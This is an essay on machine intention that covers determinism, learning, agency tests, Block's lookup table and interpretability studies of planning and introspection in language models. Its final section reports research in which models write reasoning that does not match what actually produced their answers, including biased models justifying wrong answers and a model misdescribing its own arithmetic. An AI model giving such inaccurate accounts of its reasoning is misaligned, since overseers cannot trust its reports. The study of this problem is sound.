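The strong form also makes determinism necessary for intention. This is doubtful even when everyone agrees on the input, because acting at random is sometimes the best way to achieve a goal.

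Consider the last round of a simplified poker game with 100 in the pot. The program has a strong hand or a weak hand, with equal probability. Its opponent has a middling hand, which beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The program can bet 100 or not bet. If it bets, the opponent can fold, which gives the program the pot, or call by putting in another 100, after which the better hand wins everything. If the program doesn't bet, the better hand wins the pot. With a strong hand, the program always bets. With a weak one, it has to decide whether to bluff, and its opponent may have worked out its strategy:

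| With a weak hand, the program | Opponent's best reply | Program's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | always fold | 50 |
| always bluffs | always call | 50 |
| bluffs half the time, at random | all replies equally good | 75 |

If the program bluffs half the time and the opponent always folds, the program wins 100 in three rounds out of four, an average of 75. If the opponent always calls, the program gains 200 in half the rounds and loses 100 in a quarter of them, which also averages 75. Both fixed rules do worse because the opponent can exploit them.

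Suppose the program has calculated this strategy to win as much as possible. It gets a weak hand, bets, and the opponent folds. On the strong form, it didn't intend to bet, because it doesn't always bet with a weak hand. Yet the bet was part of a plan to win money. A human player might get the same effect by bluffing when the second hand of her watch is in the first half of the minute, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't meant to bluff.

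The defender can again count the seed as input, which makes the program deterministic. But we could replace the random number generator with a device that measures radioactive decay. There would be no seed to count, and if decay is a matter of chance, nothing else could take the seed's place. The program would play the same strategy for the same reason and win just as much, but the strong form would imply that it no longer intends its bluffs.

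We could also remove the randomness without changing the strategy much. The program could bluff with a weak hand whenever its highest card is red. An opponent who knew this rule but couldn't see the cards still couldn't exploit it. On the strong form, this version does intend to bluff. It is hard to believe that deciding by the colour of a card instead of by an atom gives a program the intention to deceive its opponent.

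The poker case is no problem for the weak form, but a defender of the strong form would have to loosen what "fixed" means.

### Fixed probabilities and the fair die

The natural repair is to require fixed probabilities in place of a fixed output:

A machine intends to respond to *x* with probabilities *P* if and only if its possible outputs have those probabilities every time it receives *x*.

An ordinary deterministic program is then a special case in which one output has a probability of 1. The poker program passes with or without the radioactive device, because its probability of betting with a weak hand is always one half.

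Language models almost pass this test, because the weights and the temperature fix a set of probabilities for each prompt, except that the batch can slightly alter the scores and therefore the probabilities. A defender could reasonably ignore such small changes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would give the bank's model a new intention even though all its scores stay the same. That is a little odd, but the model's behavior would also change, since it would refuse more often.

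A more serious problem is that, under the repair, the poker program intends a mixture of bets and passes, but we wanted to say that it intended this particular bluff. The woman with the watch has a general plan to bluff half the time, and on a given hand she also means to make the other player fold.

The repair also lets in too much. A fair die responds to every proper throw with the same probabilities:

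P(1) = P(2) = … = P(6) = 1/6.

By this definition, a die intends to land on each face a sixth of the time. If anything, it meets the definition more easily than a language model does, because its probabilities don't depend on how many other people are throwing dice. Restricting the definition to designed things would not exclude dice, since people design them to have these probabilities.

Unlike the die, the poker program has a reason for its probabilities. If the bet falls from 100 to 50, the opponent risks less by calling, so the best strategy is to bluff with only a third of the weak hands. A program that calculates its strategy will change to a third, while the die will still show each face a sixth of the time regardless of the bet.

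## Whether a learned rule differs from a written one

The bank's programmer typed both limits of the handwritten loan tree, but nobody chose the weights of the trained network. Many people would therefore say that the tree only follows the bank's rule, while the network has worked something out for itself. Under the determinism definition, both have the same intention because they give the same answers, and the arithmetic inside the network gives some reason to treat them alike.

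### Rewriting a network as a tree

A very small network can compute the bank's rule. With *x* for the sum in thousands:

h₁ = max(0, *x* − 2)

h₂ = max(0, *x* − 5)

*y* = h₁ − 2h₂

The network approves the loan if *y* is above 1 and refuses it otherwise. Its hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are numbers it computes between input and output. Each is a ReLU, which stays at zero until the sum passes a threshold and then rises with it.

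The units start to rise at 2 and 5, so there are three cases:

- If *x* is at most 2, both units are zero, so *y* = 0 and the network refuses.
- If *x* is above 2 but at most 5, then *y* = *x* − 2, which is above 1 when *x* is above 3.
- If *x* is above 5, then *y* = (*x* − 2) − 2(*x* − 5) = 8 − *x*, which is above 1 when *x* is below 7.

The network therefore approves exactly the sums between 3 and 7 thousand, as the handwritten tree does:

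| Sum (thousands) | h₁ | h₂ | *y* | Network | Handwritten tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve | above 3 and below 7: approve |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | approve | above 3 and below 7: approve |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | refuse | above 3 but not below 7: refuse |

The three cases are already a decision tree. It checks whether the sum is above 2, then whether it is above 5, and then compares it with 3 or 7. This tree is clumsier than the programmer's, but it also consists only of yes-or-no questions.

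*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that the method is general. Each ReLU checks whether its input is above zero. Once the results of all these checks are known, the rest of the network reduces to a simple formula such as 8 − *x*. A decision tree can make the same checks one after another and apply the right formula at the end of each branch, so its output equals the network's exactly. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this formally for every ReLU network in which information flows in only one direction.

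Each hidden unit can double the number of branches in the tree, so *n* units give up to 2ⁿ. Our network has two units and four possible branches, one of which is impossible because no sum is both at most 2 and above 5. With 64 units there could be 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the branches as a challenge, and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents a faster way to do the conversion. When a tree is converted to a network, *M* units are enough to reproduce certain trees with 2ᴹ end points, according to Jaakkola and Lee in *Locally Constant Networks*.

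Converting a small network to a tree can be useful. Aytekin trained a network to compute *x*² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 branches, but only five remained after he removed those that no input could reach. The shorter tree needs about 2 additions and multiplications per answer, compared with 16 for the network. The tree also shows what the network failed to learn. Above 1, the network computes 3.47*x* − 2.83, so it gives about 14.5 for the square of 5 instead of 25. For −5 it gives about 15.1.

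Many language models use smooth curves instead of ReLUs. Aytekin extends the result to these models by treating a curve as infinitely many straight pieces, but this makes the tree infinitely wide, and he admits that it may not be useful.

The argument that the handwritten tree can't intend anything because it only answers yes-or-no questions also applies to the small network. But the two programs are equivalent only in what they compute. They can still differ in why they came to compute it, and in whether they would have computed something else if the bank's loans had turned out differently. People who think learning matters usually appeal to one of these differences.

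### Why an inner state has its effect

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a behaviour on a particular occasion, and a structuring cause explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger has this effect. Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) illustrates the difference with a friend's garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This explains how the door opened, but not why the friend connected a thermostat to it, which may have been to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

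A request for 8 thousand triggers the refusal in both versions of the loan program. What structured them to refuse is different.

Dretske wanted to know how the meaning of an inner state could help explain what a system does. He started from indication, which is little more than reliable correlation. An engineer connects a thermostat's metal strip to the heating because the strip's curve indicates the temperature. The curve's meaning therefore helps explain what the thermostat does, but only because the engineer knows about it.

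Dretske's main example of the alternative is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. At first, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but doesn't make the rat press the lever. Pressing the lever brings food only when the light is on. After enough rewards, the brain state begins to cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. No engineer had to know what the state indicated. Dretske held that the state now represents the light and is a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

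Something similar happens in the loan network. Suppose that training has settled everything except the weight on h₂, which we can call *w*, so that *y* = h₁ + *w*h₂. The weight starts at 0, and the examples set the right score for 8 thousand at 0. The network gives 6, an error of 6. A standard training step then changes the weight as follows:

change in *w* = −0.1 × error × h₂,

where 0.1 is a step size that the developer picks. For this request h₂ is 3, so *w* falls by 1.8. The next time, the score is 6 − 1.8 × 3 = 0.6, and *w* falls by another 0.18 to −1.98. It keeps getting closer to −2. A request for 4 thousand doesn't change *w* at all, because h₂ is then zero.

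h₂ came to count against approval because it indicates a large sum, and the bank had refused requests for large sums. That correlation explains why *w* settled at −2, even if the arithmetic explains every step without mentioning what h₂ indicates. If the bank had approved and refused large requests at random, *w* would not have settled there.

A program can also learn a tree's questions from examples. One method is to try limits halfway between neighbouring examples and keep whichever leaves the fewest mistakes. Suppose the past requests were for 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousand, and the bank approved only the middle two. A limit of 5 would leave two mistakes, because there would be an approval and a refusal on each side. A limit of 3 or 7 would leave only one. If the method picks 3 first, it will then add 7 to remove the remaining mistake. The resulting tree has the same questions as the programmer's.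 On Dretske's account the two trees still differ, because only the learned tree's limits have their effect without anyone having known what they should be.

Conversely, a programmer could work out the five numbers in our small network on paper and type them in. On Dretske's account, this network would then belong with the handwritten tree, because the account separates written programs from learned ones, whether they are trees or networks.

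Dretske would not have welcomed this conclusion. According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed networks that learn.

Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection must come from learning, since evolution or design could also set it up. One answer is that too many things would qualify if learning weren't required. For example, the scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in it must track the season, but it would be odd to say that thought governs the colour of its flowers. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself, and suggests that an agent may also need some independence from what its designers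 knew.

Even if Dretske is right, he has shown only that h₂ has intentionality. A belief that the sum is large isn't an aim to do anything about it. Lockery and Stich doubt that his account captures even human beliefs, although they think it identifies a kind of representation useful in explaining animals.

### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that labels images, develops an inner pattern that indicates pandas, and training connects the pattern to the label "panda" because of what it indicates. But AlexNet doesn't pursue a goal. In supervised learning, which produced both AlexNet and the loan network, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the network's output doesn't affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and the system's output affects its next input.

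A loan agent might be able to ask for documents, which earns nothing, and then approve the loan, which earns 80. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts the estimated value of an action in proportion to

reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate),

where γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate is 0, the figure for asking for documents is 0 + 0.9 × 80 − 0 = 72. The agent comes to ask for documents because of what asking leads to.

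Butlin holds that this sensitivity during learning is what makes a system an agent. By that standard, the loan network is not an agent, and neither is a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learning agent, even if the two always act alike. He also denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, which seems to meet his condition, at least on tasks with many steps.

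The condition may be too strict in another way. A program could learn by trial and error which loans earn a fee, even if each customer is unrelated to the last and its answers don't affect its later inputs. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve such problems as agents. Yet the fee explains why this program approves a loan, just as it explains why the other agent asks for documents.

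### Whether the program would have adapted

Dretske and Butlin look at how a system came to behave as it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead counts as an agent any system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. Kenton and colleagues think that asking whether a system would adapt in this way is better than asking how much a goal shortens the description of what the system actually does, since a goal may fit the rock's behaviour by accident.

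Their simplest example is a mouse on ice. It can choose left or right, but it goes where it chose only with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse goes where it chose only a quarter of the time. The two figures then swap. A mouse that had found this out through repeated trials would choose left in order to end up on the right.

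To apply this test to the loan program, suppose that the learned versions get their examples automatically from the bank's records. A loan that made money counts as one to approve, and a loan that lost money counts as one to refuse. At first only loans of 4 and 6 thousand make money, but then loans of 6 thousand start to lose money as well. None of the finished programs will change, because their limits and weights are fixed. But if the bank repeats the training on new records, both learned versions will change, even if nobody at the bank has noticed the losses. The tree's upper limit will fall from 7 to 5, halfway between 4 and 6, and the network will have different weights.

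| Program | Do inner states have their effect because of what they indicate, without a programmer who knew it? | Would the finished program adapt? | Would the process that made it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tree | no | no | yes, if the programmer notices |
| Network with weights typed in by hand | no | no | yes, if the programmer notices |
| Learned tree | yes | no | yes, when training is repeated |
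| Trained network | yes | no | yes, when training is repeated |

The two trees get different verdicts, and so do the two networks, while the learned tree and the trained network get the same verdicts throughout. But none of the finished programs is an agent by the test in *Discovering Agents*. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and consider most reinforcement learning agents to be agents only together with their training process, because the finished policy is frozen. Butlin disagrees, and counts a frozen policy as an agent if the right kind of learning produced it.

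MacDermott and colleagues found a weakness in the formal version of the test, which uses a causal diagram with extra variables for how each part of the system works, such as how slippery the ice is. If we diagram essentially the same mouse without those variables, the test no longer identifies an agent. Kenton and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the result depends on which variables the researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids the problem because it doesn't need the extra variables.

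### Programmers adapt their code too

The last column of the table suggests that a program can be sensitive to consequences without learning. If loans of 6 thousand lose money, a competent programmer will lower the limit. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. Ordinary tools also reflect what will happen when people use them. Powers observes that the handle of a well-designed shovel is shaped to fit the human hand.

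This reply supports Johnson's claim that learning changes nothing of importance, but the two processes still differ. When the programmer lowers the limit, she believes that larger loans lose money and wants the bank to avoid losses. Her belief and desire explain the change, so we gain nothing by crediting the program with an intention too. When training lowers the limit, nobody may believe anything about loans of 6 thousand. The bank chose the aim of making money but not this way of pursuing it.

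That is a reason to think learning can partly substitute for a programmer's intentions. It isn't yet a reason to attribute an intention to the frozen network, because the network was sensitive to profit only during training.

A program can also respond to changed consequences without learning. A programmer could write a program by hand that calculates its fee and recalculates if someone enters a new one. This program seems to fit the informal definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents*, but Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by the programmer isn't enough for agency, because the program hasn't learned anything.

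### A duplicate that never learned

The same disagreement arises over a person with no past. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, usually called Swampman, would walk and talk as Davidson did, but Davidson denied that it had thoughts. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) quotes him as writing that it can't recognise Davidson's friends, "since it never cognized anything in the first place". Millikan had said in 1984 that such a double would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

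This is easier to imagine with software. A random number generator might produce the five numbers in our loan network. The resulting file would be identical to the trained network's, and the two programs would always give the same answers. On Dretske's account, h₂ represents a large sum in the trained network and nothing in the random one. An ordinary copy of the trained file is different because its numbers still result from training.

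Another of Dretske's examples gives this verdict some support. He imagined a whirlwind that assembles an exact double of his car. The needle on its fuel gauge would move as the tank emptied, but nothing would have given the gauge the function of showing how much fuel was left, so it couldn't be wrong. A history of learning can supply a standard for what counts as wrong. If the trained network approved 7.5 thousand, we could call that a mistake given what its training rewarded, whereas the random file was never supposed to do anything. The determinism definition had trouble with bugs because a mapping from inputs to outputs contains no such standard.

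But intention seems different. Suppose Swampman walks to a fridge for a beer, finds it empty and goes to the shop. Something in his present state guides him just as it would have guided Davidson, even though he has no past. He would also change his plan if he learned that the shop was closed, so he passes the test in *Discovering Agents* from his first minute. It is hard to see what more he would need to intend to get a beer.

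Defenders of the historical view often reply that representation is a scientific kind, like water, and that our reactions to freak cases don't show what counts as representation. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* argues that the standard objections don't affect the Swampman case if we treat it as an illustration, and that we can still learn something about cognitive science from it.

The two sides still disagree about whether a system's past is part of what makes it intend something or only explains how it came to be the way it is. Running the programs can't settle this, because both sides expect the trained network and its accidental double to refuse 8 thousand every time.

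## Whether inner states matter or only the mapping from input to output

The bank could replace its handwritten loan tree with a table that lists every sum up to 10 thousand with the right answer next to it. The table would refuse 8 thousand as reliably as the tree does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined such a table for conversation to show that a machine could answer just as an intelligent person would without being intelligent. If the same is true of intention, a definition that mentions only the mapping from input to output omits something essential about what happens in between.

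### Block's table of conversations

Block attacked the theory that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a questioner types. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers writing down every such conversation in which one speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

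In another version, the programmers store only one reply for each point a conversation could reach. This machine always gives the same reply to the same conversation, so it satisfies even the strong form of the determinism definition.

Block thinks that a machine that looks up its replies in a table "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance in Jones's games is theirs. But if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents. He also doesn't require a thinker to work the way humans do. Martians whose minds worked quite differently could be as intelligent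 as we are, as long as they didn't work like the table.

Block wrote about intelligence, but his example is at least as much of a problem for the determinism definition. Suppose Aunt Bertha, tired of the questions, types "You are a bore" to make the questioner leave, and would always do so at this point in this conversation. The programmers foresaw this, so the machine types the same sentence. If Bertha and the machine always give the same output for the same input, the definition implies that they have the same intention. But Bertha wants the questioner to leave, while the machine has only looked up a stored reply. Even the programmers only wanted the machine to sound like Bertha, not to make the questioner leave.

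Behavioural tests of intention have the same problem. If the questioner had said he was just leaving, Bertha would have wished him a pleasant evening instead of insulting him, because the programmers had foreseen that remark too. The machine would have done the same if it had been trying to get rid of him, since he was already going.

### Whether it matters that the table could not exist

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers a rough estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and a conversation lasts for 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

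(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replied that his machine only has to be conceivable. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable machine that has the capacity but lacks intelligence refutes the definition. The same kind of case could refute the determinism definition. A defender could instead offer it as a rule of thumb for machines that exist. The size of the table would then matter, because any actual machine that could talk like Bertha would have to do something cleverer than look up its replies. But the mapping would then be evidence of an intention rather than the intention itself.

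A defender could also amend the definition to exclude any machine that needs an impossibly large store. Block discussed a similar amendment for intelligence and pointed out that it gives up the original idea, because it restricts how the machine produces its answers.

In April 2026, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turned this kind of condition into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ *N* / *C*.

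A system's density is log₂ *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can give and *C* is the number of bits it takes to describe it. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The multiplication method that children learn at school uses the same table and perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying and lining up digits, for a total of about 800 bits, but it works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ ways to choose two *n*-digit numbers, so the method's density is roughly 6.6*n*/800, which is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit ones.

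A lookup table gets longer with every new problem, so its density falls towards zero. Choi estimates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a table that covers 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

In Choi's terms, a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get bigger, which requires a finite rule that the system can apply repeatedly. He identifies intentionality with having such a rule, provided that it produces correct and independent outputs. In his view, language models qualify, unlike the table, because the same fixed weights produce every new word.

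This explains well what the table lacks, but it doesn't explain intention. The school method may be about numbers, as a map is about Lisbon, but it isn't trying to do anything. The closest thing to an aim in Choi's scheme is the rule's check for whether to stop, which an egg timer also has. Choi claims only that density measures a capacity that helps in reaching goals, whatever they are. The written and trained versions of the loan program also fail his condition, because each has only two possible outputs, however large the sums get.

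Another of Block's machines is a harder case for Choi. It contains a record of every particle in someone's body and calculates how they move, and so what the person would type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it seems to have the finite rule that Choi asks for. Block thought that this machine would also lack intelligence, because it would be computing the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. That is much harder to believe than his verdict on the table. A simulation of Bertha would contain some state corresponding to her wish to be rid of the questioner, and altering that state would remove the insult, whereas the table contains only the entry itself.

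### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can look for states of this kind in language models. In 2025 Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

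To test whether these patterns affected the output, the researchers altered them. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the one for the rhyming sound, it ended in "jaguar", as Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports. Earlier words in the line changed too. Without "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The researchers also planted patterns for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, altering the patterns had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

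Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that this evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. They looked for the same thing in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they recorded its activity at the end of many lines of each kind and computed

change = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines).

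They added this change at a single point, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes.

To examine the words before the rhyme, one test took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word, and gave the rest back to the model without the first line. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although they no longer had anything to rhyme with. The earlier words must already have been leading up to it. The same kind of change also worked on answers to questions. When it moved a model's answer from "eye" to "heart", the model became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

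In one model, Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect to two attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In four examples, changing the activity of only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect.

A table of couplets could contain exactly the verses the model writes, and under the determinism definition both would be equally intentional. But nobody could change how the table ends a line by suppressing a planned rhyme, because the table contains no plan.

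### Asking a model whether it meant to say something

People can usually tell whether they said what they meant. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar ability in Anthropic's models. Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

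The models could have disowned the word "bread" just by rereading the conversation and judging it an odd answer. To test this, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from when it was reading the sentence, before the reply. He derived the concept by recording the model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. The text was the same with and without the planted concept, so rereading can't explain the difference.

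Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and included several controls. Planting the concept of a different word did not account for the effect, and planting the right concept after the reply didn't produce it. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted concept had overwritten it. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and only when he planted the concept slightly over halfway through the network's layers. The acceptances include some answers in which the model first accepted the word and then took this back, because he didn't count these as denials.

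In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might plant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials where he planted nothing, the models Anthropic offers to customers never reported a planted thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this second experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 54 percent of the trials with coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 percent. Neither model reported one when none had been planted. But the models named the right concept in at most 14 percent of trials, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can register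 that something is unusual without having access to what it is.

Some of the detections may also reflect a general tendency to answer yes. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was planting thoughts in a cow. It reported planted thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also cites Godet's finding that a model did better than chance on a detection task without yes-or-no answers.

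The "bread" experiment is less open to this criticism because the matching concept had an effect that an unrelated one did not. But Lederman and Mahowald didn't repeat it, so the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own models.

Even if the result holds up, the model seems to check only whether an earlier state *matches* the word. Lindsey wrote the word "bread", so the planted concept didn't cause it. On Davidson's account, a person's reasons have to cause what she does, so the model was wrong to say it had meant to say "bread". People might make the same mistake. If a hidden loudspeaker played the word in a woman's voice just as she was about to say it, she might well believe she had spoken.

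### An intention or a forecast

Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks when he suggests how the models do this, and he equates them with the model's earlier predictions of the next word. The running program picks its words from those predictions, so it is hard to tell whether the state for "rabbit" is an intention or only a forecast.

In an example from Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. An intention is like the list, and a forecast is like the notes, except that a forecast is made in advance.

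The state for "rabbit" has something in common with the list. It makes the line end in "rabbit" and helps to select the words that lead there, whereas a weather forecast doesn't make it rain. But anyone who wanted to predict other people's verse would need a similar state. Poets choose their words to lead up to a rhyme, so someone who expects "rabbit" has a reason to expect a comparison first. One of the researchers makes a similar point in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the study. A model asked what we call someone who studies the stars has to work out that "astronomer" is coming in order to predict "An". So even training a model only to predict the next word rewards planning on a very small scale.

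Perhaps the same state can be an expectation or an intention, depending on what the model is doing. When the model reads someone else's poem, its expectation of "rabbit" has no effect on the poem, and it has to change the expectation if the poet chooses another word. When the model is writing the poem, the same state influences how the line ends.

One way to test this would be to change the line partway through. Suppose the model is on course to end the line with "rabbit", and a researcher inserts the words "His hunger was a powerful". A writer set on "rabbit" would look for another way to reach it, while a forecaster would expect "habit" instead. This test would change the line and observe the effect on the model's internal state, the reverse of what Anthropic and Maar and colleagues did.

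"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. On Bratman's account, an intention settles a question, but a model with two candidates active hasn't yet settled on either. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model, unlike the table, has a state that comes before the words and guides them, but weaker evidence that it is committed to anything.

### Whether words need intentions to mean something

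Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions that speakers have. They argue:

1. Words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning on a particular occasion.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So what they write has no meaning.

To support the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false, so what she meant by "bat" determines what she said, even though another reading would be more natural to her listeners. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

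They hold that intention doesn't require a conscious decision, and that someone has an implicit intention if an inner representation leads to what she says. Sita, for example, says "bat" because she is thinking of a flying animal. They think language models lack even implicit intentions. The software converts text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat it means. Training then teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which. They argue that if the model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

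The point about numbering is weak because the number is only where the processing starts. The network then combines each word with the words around it, so its activity at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The rhyme experiments also found inner states that lead to particular words, which looks a lot like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it. They could answer that the state stands for the word "rabbit" and not for the animal. Anthropic found that its model represents some concepts in the same way in several languages, which suggests that these states stand for more than strings of letters, though it doesn't prove that they refer to anything in the world.

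Mandelkern and Linzen think that a speaker needs much less. They imagine a student, called Lucy in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. The text that a language model learns from has the same history of use, so the model could also refer to Peano when it writes "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen say that if this takes any intention, it is only a very slight one, to take part in a community's language, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

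Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor, so a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. They add that a general intention to speak English wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita meant.

This dispute leaves much about machine intention unsettled. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's text can mean something even if the model intends almost nothing, so our understanding it is poor evidence of an intention behind it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, someone still has to show independently that models lack the relevant intentions. Their argument also covers only intentions to communicate, and there are other kinds, such as a dog's intention to get a bone when it digs for one.

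### Aims that models write down

Reasoning models often write down an aim before they answer. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans, the model might write "I should refuse this loan to protect the bank" and then refuse it. That sentence looks like a statement of the model's intention, but it may not be one.

But the written aim need not have caused the refusal. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it, and add that this also happens in newer reasoning models. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* compared the rhymes to a similar case in mathematics, where the model settled on a number and then wrote the steps that led to it, just as it had settled on a rhyme and then written the line. A state may well guide the model in such cases, but the model's written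 reasoning doesn't describe that state.

A model can also misdescribe its reasoning when nobody has tried to mislead it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, the standard school method. But one part of the network had estimated the sum at about 92, while another had computed that the last digit was 5. The model had learned to add and to explain addition in different ways.

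Choi thinks it is a mistake to expect more than reasons that make sense of an answer. When we ask people why they said something, we don't want a report on their neurons. That is reasonable if we only want to know whether the answer is right. But an intention depends on the reason for which someone actually acted, and "to protect the bank" can be an excellent reason for refusing a loan even if it played no part in the refusal.

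The written aim sometimes affects the output, because a model reads its own reasoning as it writes. When researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning about a grid, the model often changed its move. The bank could similarly replace "to protect the bank" with "to lend as much as possible" and see whether the model still refuses. If it does, the stated aim probably had little effect on the decision.

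Block's table could also state aims. If the questioner asked why it had been so rude, it would answer that it wanted to be left alone. It would give that answer because the programmers knew that Bertha would.
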